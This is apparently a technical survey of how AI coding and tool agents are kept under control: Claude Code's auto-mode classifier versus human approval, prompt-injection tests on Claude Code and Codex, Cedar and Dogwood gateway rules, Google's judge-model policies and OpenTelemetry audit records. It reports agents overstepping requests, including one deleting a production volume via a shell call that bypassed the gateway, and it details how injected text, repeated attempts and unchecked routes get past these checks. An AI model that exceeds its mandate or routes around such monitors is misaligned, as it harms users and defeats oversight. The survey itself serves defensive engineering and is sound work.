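Anthropic studied its own product shortly before a change it stood to benefit from, and it chose which dangerous commands to use. It does not report how many different commands it used. If it reused a few dozen, the classifier's 89 per cent is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. Anthropic also reports no false-positive rate for either side, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

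The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. A developer who could lose a real database might review commands more carefully, but the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The gap is so large that the setting is unlikely to explain all of it, but 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how well an engineer reviews commands on her own production system.

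People did much better in an independent study with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) took 113 people without a professional software background through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action, some relied on a model, and some wrote standing rules. The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions and 14.5 points less than the model, which implies that people deciding case by case did about 5.6 points better than the model. Each of the reported gaps is uncertain by about 12 points, so this does not establish that people were better, but the result is very different from the 75-point deficit in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts about familiar matters such as spending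 money and deleting things, whereas a developer may answer hundreds about shell commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

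These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions out of the same total, but the pipeline flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, perhaps because sessions with blocked attempts are more likely to be flagged. The shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes were equally safe. Users also choose the mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review production changes by hand would put the riskiest work in the manual group. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little to the experiment's evidence.

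### Where to ask people

The same users who reject 3 per cent of permission prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. In plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then writes a plan, and normally does not edit source code until the user accepts it. The user can accept the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, accept it and check each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning.

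The difference suggests that people still exercise judgment when the question is about the task. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they can tell whether the agent has understood the request, whereas a single command comes up mid-task and often requires technical knowledge that the prompt does not supply. The 39 per cent figure is evidence that users engage with plans, but it does not show that they catch dangerous ones. Users reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and nobody has tested how many would notice a dangerous step inserted into one.

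The findings on scope give a better reason to ask at this stage. If missing limits cause most of a checker's errors, it is most useful to get those limits before the agent starts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, likewise suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task first rather than rely only on approval of individual actions. Asking for general rules seems to work less well. Yan's participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreach when the prompts came. People may find it easier to decide on a plan for one task, which is more concrete than a rule about all deletions, but no study here compares the two.

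Approving a plan cannot replace checking each call. A plan rarely contains the final arguments, such as a volume's identifier, and it is written before the agent runs into problems. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after it met a credential mismatch, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have included the deletion. A runtime could require a new plan when the agent departs from the old one, but it would need a way to detect the departure.

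### The comparison with Codex

The tests so far mostly concern agents that overstep while trying to help. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex handle prompt injection. Codex's Auto-review mode also has a model approve actions. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or fraud.

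| Product and model | Model checks actions | No approval check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The percentages for Codex correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts, and Claude's 0.09 per cent to 2 in 2,160 across the three models. The attacks almost never worked on Claude even without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. It is more informative about Codex, where turning on the checker cut successes by about two-thirds. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

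The test was also limited because the attackers had optimised their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the systems under test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, which might have done better. Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the attempts repeat only 72 scenarios. Treating each scenario as one case raises that bound to about 4 per cent, and the bound applies only to attacks of the same sort.

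A determined attacker would not use the same sort of attack. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in late August 2026 an outside researcher, Rehberger, tried attacks designed for Claude Code in auto mode, which succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of a handful of runs. Willison (2026) discusses auto mode in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article. He finds the case against constant prompts convincing but notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of the injection results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

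Targeted testing can improve the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed some of the successful ones to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Among attacks Anthropic had not received, the updated version caught about half of those the earlier one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier one had caught.

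### Production infrastructure and current defaults

In March, Anthropic called auto mode unsuitable as a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its August article reports that people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This advice is consistent with the low catch rate if carefully reviewing a few important commands works much better than routinely clicking through prompts. That is plausible, and Yan's results suggest it too, but Anthropic's study did not test it.

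Some customers already divide the work this way. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, so those commands never reach the classifier.

When auto mode launched in March, developers had to enable it. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in. By 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described version 2.1.283 in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed the same default for version 2.1.322 on 12 November. In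 late October Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

From version 2.1.302, unattended scripts that call Claude Code without choosing a mode start in Manual, where Claude Code asks before each action. Since nobody is there to answer, it denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or a program to decide. Claude Code also starts in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. An administrator who wants the same approval gate everywhere has to set the mode explicitly, because the default depends on the version and on how the session starts.

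## Fixed rules at a gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, checks tool calls against fixed rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, can give different answers to the same call. AWS previewed the AgentCore feature, called Policy, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). It reached general availability in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The rules work well for limits on a single call. Limits on the total across several calls are harder, and AWS began to support them only in August 2026.

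### How the gateway decides

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for keeping the rules outside the agent's code so that a manipulated model cannot change them. A call passes through the gateway as follows.

1. The agent sends a tool call over MCP, with a token that identifies the user.
2. If the customer has installed an interceptor, a small program that can inspect or change the call, the gateway runs it.
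3. The policy engine, which is AgentCore's policy decision point, treats the call as a request with four parts. The principal is whoever makes the call, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and the context holds the tool's arguments and the current time.
4. The engine compares the request with every rule and returns allow or deny.
5. The gateway either calls the tool or returns a refusal to the agent.

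Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system that generates Cedar rules, describes their general form. Each rule permits or forbids, and its scope names the principals, actions and resources it covers. It can also have a `when` condition, which must be true for the rule to apply, and an `unless` condition, which must be false.

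The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. A gateway with an empty policy engine therefore blocks every request, and a single matching forbid overrides any number of permits. The order of the rules does not matter, because the engine checks only whether matching rules exist. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so an administrator who adds a rule in the wrong place can disable another one.

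The gateway also applies the rules when an agent requests the list of tools, before any call takes place. It leaves out tools that the current rules would always deny, so the model normally receives no information about them.

### A policy for the refund agent

Suppose the shop raises its limit and lets the agent refund any amount below 200 dollars when it acts for someone in the support role. It also wants to stop all refunds to customer account C-4471, which it suspects of fraud. The refund tool now takes the account as an argument alongside the order and the amount. Two rules express this:

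```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.account == "C-4471" };
```

Three requests, all from the support role, give these results:

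| Refund requested | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 dollars to account C-1022 | yes | no | allow |
| 150 dollars to account C-4471 | yes | yes | deny |
| 250 dollars to account C-1022 | no | no | deny |

The engine denies the 250-dollar refund, even without a rule forbidding it, because no rule permits it. It would deny a refund of exactly 200 dollars for the same reason.

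The two rules rely on the user's role, the refund amount and the account. The role comes from the user's signed token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the other two. A false amount does little harm because the payment service refunds the amount the gateway approved. A false account is more serious because a manipulated model could supply C-1022 with an order that belongs to C-4471. The forbid rule would not match, and the refund would go through unless the payment service checked who owned the order. An interceptor could prevent this by looking up the order's owner and filling in the account itself.

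The rule also compares numbers without checking their unit or currency. If the tool takes amounts in cents, `amount < 200` permits only refunds under two dollars, and if it accepts several currencies, the value of the limit depends on which one is used.

Cedar can only allow or deny a call, so it can't pause one for a manager's approval. The 150-dollar coffee grinder now falls under the limit, but Cedar would deny a 250-dollar one, and the shop would have to arrange the approval elsewhere.

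### What Cedar can prove in advance

Cedar rules cannot use loops or read and write stored data, so each rule amounts to a finite logical formula about one request. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, can then cover all possible requests at once without listing them. In general, no tool can work out the answer of a program with loops for every possible input, because the program may run for an unpredictable number of steps. Stored data adds another difficulty, because the answer then also depends on what happened before.

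AWS uses the solver to look for several kinds of mistake. If the shop's permit required the role to be both "support" and "manager", the solver would show that no request could satisfy it. If the condition were "amount at least 100 or amount below 100", the solver would show that it excluded nothing. The solver can also compare rules. In AWS's example, one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers while another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers, so the first never has any effect.

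Comparing an old policy with a new one is probably the most useful check in daily work. AWS describes an edit that loosens a policy by adding a condition to an `unless` clause, though it looks like a tightening. The added condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old policy blocked would now pass. The analysis reports the new policy as "more permissive" for that tool and "equivalent" for the other one.

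These proofs cannot establish that the rules serve their intended purpose. The solver can prove that the shop's policy never permits a refund of 200 dollars or more, but it cannot detect that the finance department wanted the limit at 100.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

The engine checks only traffic that passes through the gateway. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway from a shell, so the default denial would not have applied to that request even if the agent's other tools had been behind an AgentCore gateway.

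AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) claims that such policies "cannot be bypassed regardless of what the agent does". That is true of calls the gateway receives, but a gateway, like several other interception points, can't check calls that don't pass through it. To cover all refunds, the shop would have to ensure that only the gateway can reach the payment service, for instance by keeping the service's credentials out of the agent's environment and blocking other network routes to the service.

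### Ten refunds and a confidential file

Even when all calls go through the gateway, a Cedar rule applies to one call at a time. The shop's policy would allow ten refunds of 150 dollars to the same customer, 1,500 dollars in total, because each is below 200 dollars. It would also allow an agent to read a confidential file and then email an outsider, if the agent has permission for each action.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe formally what a rule would need in order to prevent this. They define a policy as a function of four inputs:

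π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the path (the steps the agent has completed), s\* is the step it proposes, and Σ is state shared among all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the decision.

Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Cedar does somewhat better because it also uses the arguments, but it ignores P and Σ. A limit of 500 dollars on total refunds requires P, because the policy adds the earlier refunds in the path to the proposed one and returns 1 if the sum exceeds 500. If ten separate runs each make one refund, however, no single path contains more than 150 dollars, and the policy needs Σ to calculate the total.

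For the confidential file, Kaptein and colleagues propose a graded policy. Each piece of data has a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy returns the highest level the agent has accessed divided by the maximum level. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is level 3 on a four-level scale, the policy returns 0.75. The system does not have to reread the whole path at every step, because it can keep a few running values, such as the highest level so far and whether a person has given approval.

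The paper combines the scores of several policies as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

and calls v the probability that the step violates at least one of them. That is correct only if the violations are independent. If two policies both return 0.75 because of the same confidential file, the formula gives about 0.94, although the file may represent a single risk of 0.75. A sensitivity level divided by a maximum is not a measured probability in any case, and the authors list calibration as an open problem. The formula works without difficulty for policies that return only 0 or 1, which they expect most to do. It then behaves like a set of Cedar forbids, where one violation is enough to block the call.

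The paper reports no experiments. Its statement that access control "cannot prevent action sequences" is a little too strong, because an administrator can prevent a confidential read followed by an email by never giving one agent both permissions. But access control can't allow each action on its own while forbidding the combination, and an agent that prepares reports and sends them to clients may need such a rule.

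### Session history in AgentCore

AgentCore now supplies part of this history. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. A Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so customers don't have to rewrite their existing rules. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a request event when a call arrives for authorisation, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can then look for, count or add up these events. The following one, adapted from AWS's examples, caps total refunds at 500 dollars in 24 hours:

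```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: refund
        } && tp(moment)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 500
};
```

The sum includes the refund being checked. Three refunds of 150 dollars total 450 and pass, but a fourth would bring the sum to 600, so the engine denies it.

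The word `request` matters when several calls arrive together. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives AWS's example of three 2,000-dollar transfers that arrive at once under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no transfer has finished and there are no responses to add up yet. The third transfer is denied if the rule adds up requests instead.

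AWS's pages seem inconsistent about whether refused attempts count towards such a total. The documentation says that the engine records a request event "for each authorized request", but *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that a denied refund still counts. If it does, one mistaken request for 5,000 dollars would block every later refund in the session for 24 hours. A customer can check by sending a few test requests in log-only mode, which records the engine's decisions without enforcing them.

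A second rule could forbid emails to outside addresses after the agent reads a confidential file. If the tool's output is what marks the file as confidential, the rule has to match the response event. The engine records that event shortly after the read finishes, so an email sent in between might get through. Matching the request avoids the delay, but the rule would then have to identify confidential files by name or treat every read as confidential.

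Dogwood can also require human approval. In one of AWS's examples, the agent calls a tool that asks a supervisor to approve a charge, and the engine denies refunds above 500 dollars unless the history contains an approval for the same charge from the last 30 minutes. A planted claim of approval has no effect because the engine checks for the tool's recorded result. But the supervisor approves only the charge, and the rule doesn't fix the refund amount or stop the agent from refunding the same charge twice. Other AWS examples tie the approval to exact quantities or allow each approval to be used only once, and a shop would want both.

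Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about history, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists a maximum of 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy, and a 24-hour window. Changing the temporal policies ends all open sessions, and their replacements start with no history, so every running total resets.

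### Totals across sessions

The history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can restart the count by starting a new session. AWS warns that a call limit of this kind "is not a security control against a determined caller". If the shop's own server assigns the identifier and the agent cannot change it, the 500-dollar cap holds within one chat. Even then, a customer who opens ten chats could collect 1,500 dollars.

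| Input in the formal model | Example in the shop | Where AgentCore gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (A) | the support role | the user's token |
| Path (P) | earlier refunds in this chat | session history, with Dogwood |
| Proposed step (s\*) | the refund the model requests | the tool call |
| Shared state (Σ) | refunds in other chats | nothing built in |

An interceptor could probably supply the missing state. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes one that replaces the user's token with narrower credentials and adds context to the call before the policy engine evaluates it. Similarly, the shop's interceptor could query its payments database and add the customer's refund total for the past month to the request. An ordinary Cedar rule could then compare that total with a limit. The solver could still analyze the rule, because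 the total would be an ordinary numeric input.

However, enforcing the limit correctly would then depend on the shop's code. If two chats requested refunds at the same moment, both lookups could return the same old total and both refunds could pass. To prevent this, the interceptor would have to reserve the amount in the database before letting the call continue, and release it if the refund failed.

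### Translating written rules before deployment

Few compliance officers will write the rule above by hand, so AWS lets customers describe rules in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar or Dogwood before deployment. For Dogwood, the translator first splits a document into single rules and sets aside those it cannot express. A model translates the rest, and a compiler checks that each result is grammatical and names only tools and arguments that exist. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and retries a limited number of times. The customer receives each finished rule next to the sentence it came from.

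AWS says some instructions can't be translated into rules. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't specify an action to allow or deny. Redacting a social security number would require changing the call, and the engine can only permit or refuse it. Dogwood has no calendar of bank holidays, and a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions would require more history than is available. The service labels such instructions as untranslatable, so the customer can at least see that nothing enforces them.

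Ambiguity in the original sentence is harder to detect. "No more than three refunds an hour" does not specify whether the limit applies to each customer, each account or the whole shop. The compiler would accept either "refunds up to 200 dollars" or "refunds below 200 dollars", which differ only at exactly 200 dollars, the kind of round number people tend to choose.

AWS's article on temporal policies includes a rule that is syntactically valid but does the opposite of what was intended. The rule is meant to stop an investment agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. Instead, it permits trading `unless` the adviser has been in contact during the last 15 minutes, so the agent gains the power to trade once the adviser has been out of contact that long. The article also uses separate permits for the spending cap, the approval requirement and the fresh-price requirement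 on one trading tool. Since one matching permit is enough, a trade with a fresh price would go ahead without approval. The translator's convention of writing every limit on an action as a forbid avoids this second mistake.

AWS says that checking and retrying "significantly improves" the accuracy of translation into Cedar, but gives no figure. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which one component generates Cedar rules and another criticises them until they reach a quality threshold. The nearest measurement of the general approach comes from *NOMOS*, a separate system. Its compiled gates prevented most, but not all, policy violations in retail customer-service runs.

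### Asking a judge model at run time

Google's semantic governance policies omit the translation. According to Google Cloud, customers write a rule in plain language, such as a ban on automatically processing refunds above 75 dollars, and a language model applies it as written to each proposed call. The model receives the rules, the user's request, the conversation history, the list of tools and the proposed call. It checks whether the call follows the rules and whether it fits the user's request, and the call must pass both tests. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 23 November that the feature was in preview.

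In her account of Google's example, such a judge can enforce limits that a rule about arguments cannot. A finance team's agent is allowed to send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. Applying that limit to an email requires recognising quarterly results in the text, however the agent phrased them. In another case, hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete a folder of drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it, so nobody had to foresee the attack.

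Dogwood can also do a little of this. A rule can run one of AWS's content detectors, for example to look for a social security number in a free-text field, and deny the tool call if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold. The comparison with the threshold is fixed, but the detector can be wrong, so the check is less certain than a pure Cedar rule.

A mistranslated rule is wrong in the same way every time, so a reviewer or a few test requests can expose it, and one correction fixes it everywhere. A judge, by contrast, can decide a request correctly in testing and wrongly later. Google acknowledges that verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run first. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a judge will allow a forbidden request. If a judge wrongly allowed a forbidden refund 1 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried 20 times would have an 18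 per cent chance of getting one through, whereas a fixed rule against such refunds would refuse all 20.

The judge's decisions also depend on what the conversation contains. Google advises customers to put facts that a rule needs, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. Anthropic removes tool results from the history that the judge receives in Claude Code, but Google does not say whether it does the same. If tool results stay in, text planted in them to mislead the agent can also reach the judge.

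Google has published no error rates for its judge. The closest evidence is from tests of Claude Code's classifier, whose miss rate depended heavily on how clearly the user had stated the limits. Google's judge has different inputs and explicit company rules, so its error rates could be much lower or higher.

Some failures would occur because the judge never evaluates a call. Google's gateway applies these policies to the model's answer on its way back to the agent, so a call that the agent's own code makes without the model gets no verdict. Answers that the model streams piece by piece don't get one either. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a verdict can also be missing because the customer forgot to include a request path. The sample configuration fails closed if the judge is unreachable, but that doesn't help when the gateway never calls the judge. In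 a sample log entry, approving one refund used 1,859 tokens, while a numerical comparison in Cedar uses none.

For the refund agent, fixed rules should check the refund amount and whether the account is blocked, because the shop can state these conditions exactly and a wrong answer costs money. A judge would be more useful for a rule such as "do not promise a refund before the payment service has confirmed it", which depends on what an email means. The shop could require a call to pass both checks, so that a mistaken approval from the judge could not let a refund exceed the 200-dollar limit. Google likewise describes its policies as an addition to access controls.

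## OpenTelemetry's common format for agent records

A single refund can leave records in the agent runtime, the gateway and the payment service, which may come from three different suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, was still developing one for AI agents in autumn 2026. The format describes model requests and tool calls in useful detail, but it appears to have no standard fields for who approved a call or which policy allowed it.

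### How separate services share one trace

Each span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. It usually also has the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, so monitoring software can arrange the spans as a tree. Attributes hold further details as named values, such as the model's name or the number of tokens it processed.

For one trace to cover several services, each service must pass the identifiers to the next. The usual method is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that puts them in a request header:

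```
traceparent: 00-5f2c9e1ab7d04c6e8a3b1d90c4e7f512-7a1f03c9d28b6e45-01
```

The header contains the format's version, the trace ID, the calling span's ID, and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. The payment service copies the trace ID into its own span and lists the calling span as the parent.

If a service ignores the header, the trace breaks there. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes this problem between agents and MCP servers, where it produced two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39, but they only help if both sides pass the identifiers on. In the PocketOS case, a trace of the agent's run would probably have ended at the shell command, and someone would have had to match it to Railway's logs by timestamp.

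### Agents, workflows and tools

OpenTelemetry calls its agreed names and meanings "semantic conventions". Its group for generative AI began in April 2024 with requests to models and later added agents and tools. Four kinds of span matter most for tool approval:

- `chat` covers one request to a model.
- `invoke_agent` covers one invocation of an agent. Version 1.41 distinguishes agents on a remote service from those that run inside the caller's own process.
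- `invoke_workflow`, also new in version 1.41, covers a process that runs agents and other steps "through predefined code paths", in the words of OpenTelemetry's draft.
- `execute_tool` covers one tool call. Since version 1.41, the span's name must include the tool's name.

The 150-dollar refund for the coffee grinder originally waited three hours for a manager's approval. If the shop ran it as a workflow, with the refund tool on an MCP server, the trace might look like this:

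```
invoke_workflow refund-request            10:41:55 to 13:44:20
├── invoke_agent shop-support             10:41:56 to 10:42:07
│   ├── chat                              model requests lookup_order
│   ├── execute_tool lookup_order
│   └── chat                              model requests issue_refund
│
└── invoke_agent shop-support             13:44:02 to 13:44:20
    ├── execute_tool issue_refund
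    │   └── tools/call issue_refund       on the payment server
    └── chat                              model writes to the customer
```

To keep both halves in one trace, the runtime has to save the trace identifier in its checkpoint. Otherwise the second half becomes a new trace, and only the conversation identifier connects the two. The main attributes are these:

| Attribute | Value in the refund | When it appears |
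|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | shop-support | when available |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2.3 | when available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | chat-881 | when available |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund | on the tool's span |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | order A-2291, 150 US dollars | only if the operator permits it |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | the payment service's confirmation | only if the operator permits it |

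A product can follow the format and still leave out much of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation's name and the model provider in every agent span. It requires the agent's version only if the application supplies one. A developer who manages the conversation history in their own code may also have to add the conversation identifier.

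The conventions also record the model the runtime requested separately from the model that generated the response. This matters in an investigation because a provider can use a dated version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, when the request names only `gpt-4o`.

### Still in development

Sources disagree about whether the format is finished. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on 22 June 2026 that the OpenTelemetry group had released a stable specification that month. On 9 May, Greptime had found the conventions still in development, with no public timetable for stabilising them.

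OpenTelemetry's own pages support Greptime's account. Its specification for agent spans marks every generative AI field as "Development" and only a few general fields, such as the server's address, as stable. The project then moved the conventions to a separate repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the old page is no longer maintained. The list of attributes, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, now shows "moved" in place of each field's stability.

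Moving to a new repository did not make the format stable either. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that it is marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Shah's sample code also weakens the claim of stability, because it uses `gen_ai.system`, a field that version 1.37 had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The move took place at about the time of the supposed release, so Shah may have confused the two. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the new repository to 5 May and counted 123 open issues there later that month.

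### What instability costs a buyer

Two products advertised as supporting OpenTelemetry can still send different fields. The project tells makers of existing software not to change the version of the conventions they use by default, so a product that started with version 1.36 or earlier may keep sending the old names until the customer opts in to the new ones. Anhaia reports in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* that toolkits whose makers say they follow the conventions differ on six of the most-used attributes. For example, one sends `llm.model_name` where another sends `gen_ai.request.model`.

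These differences are easy to miss. In the presentation *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that mismatched names produce zeros in dashboards without any error. The shop might have an alert that counts `execute_tool issue_refund` spans, then buy a runtime that names them `execute_tool`, as earlier versions of the conventions allowed. The alert would then count no refunds, as if none had been issued.

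One workaround is to send both the old and new names. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* proposes this for a module of Drupal, a web publishing system, and would keep the old names until a later major version. This keeps existing dashboards working but adds data to store, and anyone who adds up both sets will count the same tokens twice.

A buyer therefore has to ask which version a product sends by default and compare the actual output from the same test run. Even the version number may not be enough, because the new repository had no release to cite in a contract. Greptime and Wang recommend adopting the format anyway. Their companies sell products that store or export this telemetry, but the advice is reasonable, since translating a few changed names is usually less work than maintaining a separate format for every supplier.

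### What the format omits

The refund's trace has a gap of just over three hours between the model's request and the refund, and no standard field records the cause. The manager may have approved the refund, or the runtime may have crashed and restarted without any approval.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the format suits a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor. The format's fields identify the agent software, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. They show whether a tool runs on the client, calls an outside service or queries a data store, but not whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. The format has a standard event for evaluation results, such as a relevance score, but TinyFish found no event for a human approval and nothing that links an approval to a particular action.

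For the refund, a reviewer would need at least four further facts:

- who authorised the agent to issue refunds for the shop
- which version of the refund policy applied at 10:42
- which manager approved the call, and when
- what the manager's screen showed

People often leave what the approver saw out of the record. If the screen showed only "Refund for order A-2291", the manager approved a refund but not necessarily one of 150 dollars. The same problem arises with an approval prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py`. A record that contains only the word "approved" makes such a decision look better informed than it was.

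In May 2026, eeee2345 proposed five attributes in *OTEP* for the results of security checks on agents. They included the rule that matched, the version of the rule set, and an action of `allow`, `block`, `warn` or `ask`, where `ask` covers human approval. These would have filled part of the gap by recording the policy version, but not the approver or what the approver was shown. The proposal closed the day it opened, after a maintainer redirected the discussion to the new repository, which already had a separate issue about approving MCP tools. Wang's survey in October covers the conventions for models, agents, MCP, content and evaluation but mentions no fields for approvals or policy decisions, so the project had probably not added any by then.

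### How products fill the gap

OpenTelemetry lets developers add their own attributes, and several products record approval decisions this way. Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference* lists fields for the policy's action, the approver, and the approval status, which can be approved, denied, timed out or not required. Recording timeouts separately from denials is useful because both stop the call but need different remedies.

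Claude Code can send its own OpenTelemetry events once an administrator turns telemetry on. One of them, `claude_code.tool_decision`, records the tool's name, whether its use was accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision. The source shows whether the decision came from a configuration rule or a user's answer, and whether an approval was one-time or permanent. A company could use these events to calculate how often its developers accept prompts and whether they refuse fewer as a session goes on. But the basic fields don't include the text of the prompt or the version of the rules in force.

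The gate's decision can also have its own span. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes project's Kube Agentic Networking group, includes an example trace in which a gateway checks a permission rule before an agent reaches a tool. A separate span has an advantage over attributes on the tool's own span, because a refused call never runs and may not produce a tool span.

None of these additions are portable. A query for Waxell's `waxell.mcp.approval_status` finds nothing in Claude Code's events, so a company that uses both has to translate both products' fields into its own and check that the values mean the same thing. For instance, Waxell's `warn` lets the tool run.

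### Why operational telemetry is not yet an audit record

Engineers use telemetry to keep a service running, and they can usually tolerate missing records. An auditor needs to establish what happened in a particular case, possibly for someone who does not trust the company that kept the record. This difference affects which runs the company keeps, how much of each run it records, and who can change the record afterwards.

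Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, as Google's Dapper did. If a shop keeps one agent run in 100 at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the trace of a given disputed refund is missing. If the agent wrongly pays 40 refunds in a month, each in a separate run, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent.

Selecting traces by specific criteria is better than sampling at random, but the timing matters. When an agent's span starts, a sampler can use attributes such as the operation, provider, model and server address, which OpenTelemetry recommends supplying at that point. None of them indicates that the run will end in a refund. A sampler that waits until the run finishes can keep every trace containing a refund. Keeping only traces with errors would miss most mistaken refunds, because they usually complete without an error.

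Records can also disappear without any sampling. OpenTelemetry's standard batch exporter, which sends spans in groups, discards new ones when its queue is full so that a monitoring failure does not stop the application. That is sensible for measuring response times, but the shop might prefer to refuse any large refund whose decision record it cannot save.

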